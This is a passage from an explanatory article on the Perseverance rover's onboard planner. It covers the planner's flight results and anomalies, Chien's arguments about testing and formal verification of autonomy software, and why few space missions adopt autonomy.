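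The mission never used some of the planner's features. Parjan and Gaines had expected the second release to include activities that expand to fill spare time, but the mission left this feature switched off, along with one for making the best use of data storage. Waldram says the reasons varied, but that in every case the benefit did not justify the work of testing the feature and preparing it for operations.

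The mission also had to restrict the planner where its flexibility did not suit the hardware. For example, switching the sample-handling arm's heater puts extra load on the arm, which can disturb its force readings or even damage it. Operators therefore force the rover to stay awake through several activities in a row, even when the planner could save energy by putting it to sleep.

### Anomalies

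From October 2023 to March 2025, the mission filed 159 reports of anomalies in operations. Waldram links 25 of them to Simple Planner, using a broad definition that includes anything new in how staff worked. Staff caught far more of these problems on the ground than on the rover.

Six of the 25 reports involved failed activities. Waldram attributes three and a half of these to heating, one and a half to the planner's own code and one to a ground procedure, using halves for shared causes. In one of the software cases, an unusual way of starting a plan exposed a flaw, and the rover rejected the whole file. Many of the heating problems began on Earth, where staff still had to check automatically prepared settings by hand and could miss errors.

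The mission returned to fixed sequences only for a software update and for solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact, and never because of an anomaly. This is good evidence that the planner is dependable, although the rover's fault protection and the operators' limits were also there to contain any mistakes it made.

### Results

By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 of the roughly 700 sols since the switch. It had run 10,688 scheduling cycles, about 16 per sol. Under its control, the rover had completed 11,864 activities, driven 17.4 km and collected eight rock cores. By December 2025, the totals had passed 700 sols and 20 km, according to Chien.

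One of those cores, Sapphire Canyon, contains possible signs of ancient microbial life. The rover drilled it in July 2024 while the planner was running a three-sol plan, which shows that the mission trusted the planner with its most important work. But scientists had chosen the rock, so the sample isn't evidence that the planner made the discovery possible.

Optional activities are the clearest example of extra science. Chien reports that from sol 1319, in November 2024, to September 2025, 96% of them succeeded and they increased the total number of activities by about 7.7%. He calls the analysis informal. A short film of the sky counts the same as a long measurement of a rock, and operators might have fitted some of these observations into a fixed sequence anyway.

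Chien considers saving sols a more valuable benefit. If the rover finishes a sol with more energy, it needs fewer sols just to recharge, so the whole sequence of driving, examining and drilling goes faster. In an early example, the drive to the rover's parking place for the November 2023 solar conjunction went 70 metres further than predicted, which freed a sol for other work.

The planner can also improve measurements. SHERLOC, an instrument on the arm that searches for organic compounds, works best within a narrow temperature range. Fixed sequences often overheated it because operators allowed for the coldest likely conditions. The planner can start the heater later if the day is warm, or begin the measurement as soon as the instrument is ready. However, Waldram lists SHERLOC among the instruments that tolerate flexible heating poorly, so operators cannot give the planner much freedom with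 it.

Not all of the saved energy goes to science. In the first months, about 20% was wasted because the battery was already full. The ground tools still predict a lower battery charge than the rover actually has, so operators plan too little work to use all the saved energy. Daily planning also takes longer than the mission had hoped, averaging six and a half hours by January 2025 against a goal of five.

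In 2023, shortly before the switch, Verma and colleagues forecast in *Science Robotics* that the planner could cut energy use by up to 20% and complete some campaigns in 25% fewer sols. That would mean a third more work per sol, but the forecast was a best case for certain campaigns, so it cannot be compared directly with the gain of more than 10% in science productivity that Aerospace America reported from a paper in October 2026. Chien and colleagues wrote the same month that the rover's idle time had fallen significantly.

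The detailed flight results up to 2025 come from the JPL staff who built, tested and ran the system, and none of these results rests on a controlled comparison. The mission moved the whole rover to the new system at once, and no second rover did the same work with fixed sequences. Parjan and Gaines came closest with a simulation in which engineers reran the plans for a long drive on sols 385 to 410 with the planner in control. The simulation kept the tasks the same, whereas a comparison of results on Mars before and after October 2023 would also reflect changes in terrain, season and the tasks scientists chose.

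## Why few missions use autonomy, and what Chien thinks would earn trust

Perseverance is still an exception. In his 2022 paper on formal methods, Chien wrote that only "a small fraction of space missions" fly significant autonomy software. In a March 2025 talk, *AI for Science (Space)*, he said that AI had been in use for decades but had achieved only "a small proportion of its potential impact". He listed more than a dozen missions and observatories that had used automated scheduling, including the Hubble and James Webb telescopes, and called them "a tiny fraction" of those that could. Most of this scheduling happens on the ground, where people can inspect a schedule before acting on it, so fear of unsupervised software cannot be the only reason for the slow uptake.

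In Scientific American's 2017 article *How NASA's Search for ET Relies on Advanced AI*, Chien said that NASA is cautious because missions are expensive and take years to prepare, so the agency has to be sure that the software will always perform well, collect good science and protect the spacecraft. He did not think people had to predict its every action. He wanted it to work without micromanagement, as "an apprentice or assistant to the scientist". In late 2019 he told Silicon Republic that people were asking why anyone was using AI, and that he hoped to make it so common that they would instead ask "Why aren't you using AI?"

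### Testing, review and proof

Chien's 2022 paper is about how engineers can check autonomy software well enough to rely on it. He does not claim that poor checking explains why so few missions use autonomy. He compares three approaches. Testing means running the software on chosen inputs. Informal methods rely on people's judgement, through design reviews, code walkthroughs, safety analyses and coding rules. Formal methods use mathematical analysis or exhaustive search to prove that software has or lacks a given property.

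Testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove that none remain. Chien cites several estimates of defect rates in released software. He puts the Onboard Planner at about 56,000 lines of code, and the last column shows how many defects each rate would imply for a program of that size.

| Software | Defects left per 1,000 lines | Defects implied in 56,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle avionics | 0.1 | about 6 |
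| Leading software companies | 0.2 | about 11 |
| Broad reliability survey | 1.4 | about 78 |
| Survey of military systems | 5–55 | 280–3,080 |

Even at the Shuttle's standard, five or six defects would remain. These figures are not estimates for Perseverance, because the rates come from other software and count harmless and dangerous defects together. They also describe the defects left after all validation, so they do not measure how many testing alone would miss.

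Testing is also expensive, since engineers need simulators and a way to judge whether each result is correct. Expert review takes a lot of skilled labour. Chien's main concern is that as autonomy software becomes more complex, the number of test cases grows very rapidly and the human effort becomes unmanageable. He therefore thinks formal methods may be "the best chance for reliable autonomy", but he gives four reasons why engineers seldom use them.

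He calls the first the specification problem. To prove that a planner produces only valid plans, engineers have to describe the spacecraft model, the planner's algorithm and the meaning of "valid" in formal terms. Much of this description is needed only for the proof. It takes great effort to write and may be wrong, in which case the proof is worth little.

Spacecraft are also hard to represent in a form that proof tools can handle. One problem may combine geometry, instruments that are either on or off, energy that varies continuously, and several scales of time. Even with a good representation, the search for a proof may be intractable. Ten activities that can run in any order have about 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have more than two quintillion. Engineers can search for violations instead, which covers more cases than ordinary testing, but an incomplete search cannot rule them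 out. Finally, the work requires rare expertise. Curiosity's team used a model checker to look for timing errors in critical code, and Chien notes that world-class specialists did the analysis.

Despite all this, he is "still optimistic" and calls formal methods "an essential tool" for future space autonomy.

### Where proof would help

Chien makes a good case that complex autonomy will need more than extra tests and reviews. But formal methods may not meet that need, because they also become harder to use as programs grow. A larger program has more states to search as well as more cases to test. His conclusion holds only if engineers can find properties that are simple enough to prove and important enough to be worth the effort.

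Testing can miss timing errors between processes that run in parallel, since they may appear only when events happen in an unusual order. *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, a 2005 paper by Freed and co-authors from NASA and JPL, reports that the model checker found five such errors in Remote Agent's executive after extensive testing had missed them. A similar error in a different part of the software froze the executive in flight. A later study concluded that more automated tools would very likely have let engineers catch it before launch.

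Freed and his co-authors also describe a controlled experiment on software for K9, a NASA research rover. Model checking and two kinds of automated code analysis each outperformed traditional testing, especially at finding timing errors. Researchers then combined the techniques, using formal methods to make testing more thorough. A model checker generated every possible plan up to a certain size, and a monitor checked how the software carried out each one.

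Proof would have helped less with some of the errors on Earth Observing One. In July 2004, for example, the satellite stayed silent because its model contained a mistaken rule about the radio. Engineers could have proved that the software followed its model and still missed that mistake. To find it, they needed a test with a real radio or a review by someone who knew how the radio behaved.

Chien acknowledges that his own missions relied mainly on testing and informal methods. In a 2025 talk on Perseverance, he said the test campaign had "proved critical" to putting autonomy on a flagship mission. The formal methods he listed were a standard code analyser and tools that look for memory errors during tests. This is consistent with his 2022 argument, which is about software more complex than the Onboard Planner, but it suggests that a mission can avoid much of the problem by keeping its planner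 simple. In each run, the Onboard Planner places activities one at a time and never changes earlier placements, and the team proved that every run ends. Chien classed that proof as an informal method in the talk, but it fits his 2022 paper's definition of a formal method, so proof played a slightly larger part on Perseverance than his classification implies.

Engineers can also check each plan, which is easier than proving that a planner will never produce a bad one. Remote Agent's testers did this automatically, using a logical description of what a correct plan looks like. Chien sees an opportunity to run such checks during the mission too.

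A recent demonstration on Perseverance shows how thoroughly engineers can check a plan when they have time. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover followed waypoints that a generative AI model had chosen, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). JPL's Rover Operations Center worked with the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models identified hazards in orbital images and slope data and plotted a route around them, which human planners normally do. Engineers then ran the drive commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

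The mission team did not need to know how the model had reached its answer, because they could check the route first. Nobody can check the Onboard Planner's schedules this way before the rover carries them out, so the team has to trust the planner itself.

### Managers, budgets and proposals

Others put more weight on mission managers' reluctance. Freed and his co-authors wrote that most managers saw intelligent control software as "an unacceptable source of risk". They found this understandable because the software's decisions are hard to inspect, and the code is usually either a research product that falls short of flight standards or a custom program that has never flown. Even Remote Agent's role shrank before flight, from full control for the whole mission to partial control during a two-week period when little was at stake.

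Chien and his colleagues think the best source of trust is probably a long history of use, preferably in varied applications. However, software cannot build up a history in space until managers agree to fly it. Autonomous Sciencecraft did fly, and Chien told Scientific American that it had issued about three million commands, made over 60,000 observations and been more reliable than human operators, though he gave no figures on reliability. Few missions followed its example, possibly because managers of new deep-space probes saw little relevance in the record of an old satellite close to Earth.

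Frost (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, recalls that specialists had expected autonomy to spread quickly after Deep Space One. Frost, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, separates the objective demands on autonomy software from people's beliefs about it. The objective demands are already high, because the software must run for long periods without help, meet tight deadlines and coordinate closely linked systems. Coordinating these systems requires a mission to settle many details early, which changes when it has to spend money.

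Managers also worry that autonomy will make a simple spacecraft complicated, and some people outside the field picture a computer going out of control. Cost is a more serious concern, because the price of extra code is easier to estimate than the savings it may bring years later. Frost wanted NASA to fly autonomy first as a secondary experiment and later on missions dedicated to it. A NASA programme had sponsored Deep Space One and Earth Observing One for such purposes, but he found no long-term strategy to continue the work.

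Amini, Azari and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, doubt that demonstrations are enough. Chien endorsed this white paper, so it complements his own account. It identifies three barriers:

- NASA usually develops a technology in small, separate steps. That suits a detector or a thruster, but autonomy affects the design of the whole spacecraft, the ground systems and the staff who run them.
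- Teams competing for funding choose proven designs to avoid the appearance of risk. They get little credit for unplanned discoveries that autonomy might make possible, because these are not part of a mission's basic goals.
- NASA's directorates do not coordinate their work on autonomy, so they duplicate effort and seldom reuse what others have built.

Amini and colleagues recommend financial incentives, a deadline for replacing timed sequences with goals, and trials of autonomy on every mission that NASA extends. They also want reviewers to consider the risk of leaving out new technology.

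Only part of Amini and colleagues' financial argument is plausible. NASA's science directorate had spent $2.4 billion on operating missions over ten years, so a 20% gain in efficiency would have freed $480 million. A gain of that size is plausible because autonomy software saved Earth Observing One about $1 million of its $3.6 million annual budget, or 28%. But Amini and colleagues also say that experience supports a 1980 prediction, from a NASA study group under Carl Sagan, that automation could cut operating costs to 1% of their 1975 level. Earth Observing One's budget gives no evidence of savings on that scale.

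All three accounts come from engineers who favour autonomy and who infer managers' motives more than they document them. Still, the missions that accepted autonomy generally could not have succeeded without it. Deep Impact, for example, let its impactor steer itself because it had to hit a comet about seven kilometres wide at ten kilometres per second, and nobody could determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit in advance. A planner that makes a working rover more productive is easier to refuse, because the mission can carry on without it.

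### Different ways to build trust

In his 2025 talk, Chien described trusted autonomy as "a full lifecycle process" that runs from a project's conception to training and deployment. For example, the Perseverance team thought early about the cost of testing.

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring trust separately from technical quality, using two scales with nine levels each. One tracks how mature the software is. The other tracks who finds its performance acceptable and understandable, starting with the designer, then testers and operators, and finally the whole community of operators. People may rely on software that is not good enough if trust exceeds readiness, while good software goes unused if trust is too low.

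The top level of readiness requires success on several programmes, so the Onboard Planner cannot reach it on Perseverance alone, however well it performs. CASPER has a stronger case because it has flown on both Earth Observing One and IPEX, yet few missions use it. The scales still need work. One criterion for level 7 requires only "early prototypes" of the software, the same wording as level 3, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards.

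*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025), in the journal *Aerospace*, proposes reducing human supervision of robots on the Moon in phases. A system would have to meet set objectives in each phase before moving to the next. One model is Orbital Express, a 2007 satellite-servicing mission that used ASPEN on the ground. At first its spacecraft stopped for approval between commands, but in the final exercise they completed a long and complex sequence without stopping for approval.

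The lunar paper also draws on the Mars rovers to recommend that engineers add safeguards without removing existing ones, limit what the software may do, and make sure it stops safely when it meets a problem it cannot handle. Familiarity helped Simple Planner. Operators knew how it behaved before it took control of the rover because they had used a ground tool with the same scheduling logic since Perseverance landed. Too much supervision can also be a problem. On the International Space Station, robotics software requires operators' approval so often that they may become complacent.

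These approaches all introduce autonomy gradually and involve operators early, but their goals differ. The goal of the lunar method is full autonomy with minimal human oversight. Chien's colleagues on Perseverance gave the planner more freedom only where the benefit justified the testing. Hobbs and colleagues ask whether people's trust matches the quality of the software, a question Chien does not examine separately in his talk. He says the planner's flight record validates the operators' trust, but that record does not measure how much they trust the planner.

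Scientists also have to trust the software. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if the software chooses which data to return, a bias in its choices could undermine the scientists' conclusions. They credit this point to work with a framework from the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation. *Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy* describes how the corporation and JPL applied the framework to two JPL projects.

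Researchers disagree more deeply over whether small steps lead to routine use of autonomy. Freed and his co-authors wanted managers to let software adjust the timing of activities, then their order, then the methods, and eventually the goals, because asking for "large leaps of faith" had met with little success. Perseverance's first two releases followed the first two of these steps. Amini and colleagues object that developing separate functions gradually has failed to produce autonomy that missions routinely use. Both views can be right, because small steps worked on Perseverance when one team planned them as a series for one rover, but a new mission may have to start over.

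### Missions too far away for help

Perseverance could do its job without a planner, though more slowly, but Chien argues that missions to more distant worlds could not. In his March 2025 talk, he called AI "central" to ambitious concepts for finding life beyond Earth. Aerospace America reports him saying that a spacecraft on the surface of Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter, would need to make decisions in real time because of the communication delay. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* describes a Europa lander concept in which signals would take 45 minutes each way and contact would be lost for 42 hours at a time.

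A vehicle under Europa's ice would be even more isolated. Chien told Scientific American in 2017 that it might spend a year melting through the ice and then explore alone for six months to a year. A probe at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, would wait about nine years for a reply from Earth. *Can AI find extraterrestrial life?* (Velasco, 2024) quotes him calling the search for life in another star system "the ultimate challenge of AI in space".

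JPL has started with tests on Earth. It tested autonomy software for a Europa lander on Alaska's Matanuska Glacier in 2022. In 2022 and 2023 it took EELS, a snake-like robot designed to climb down crevasses on Saturn's moon Enceladus, to the Athabasca Glacier in Canada.

The obvious objection is that a rare and costly mission is the worst place to try something new. Frost notes that expensive, one-of-a-kind spacecraft demand high reliability, and that NASA avoids risk even on cheaper missions where it has agreed to accept more. A Europa lander would also lack much of the evidence that earned trust on Perseverance, because it would not last long enough to spend years on fixed sequences first. Perseverance's planner was late, so testers had hundreds of real plans to work with.

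But a fixed sequence would also be risky on Europa. Engineers would have to predict how a drill would behave in ice that nobody had ever touched, and if they were wrong, the lander might lose 42 hours of its short life before anyone could respond. Amini and colleagues argue more generally that planning everything in advance becomes riskier when conditions change faster than messages can travel. That risk justifies autonomy only for decisions that cannot wait for the next contact with Earth, such as how to recover from a failed drill.

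A mission can also reduce the risk by using software that has already flown elsewhere. JPL's budgets link the Europa lander to the Onboard Planner, which Chien says was partly paid for with lander funds. Freed and his co-authors point out that once engineers have validated a general planning program, a new mission mainly has to validate its own model of the spacecraft. That would save a lot of work, but mistakes in such models were the most common cause of anomalies on Earth Observing One, and engineers would have to write the Europa model before any spacecraft had landed there.
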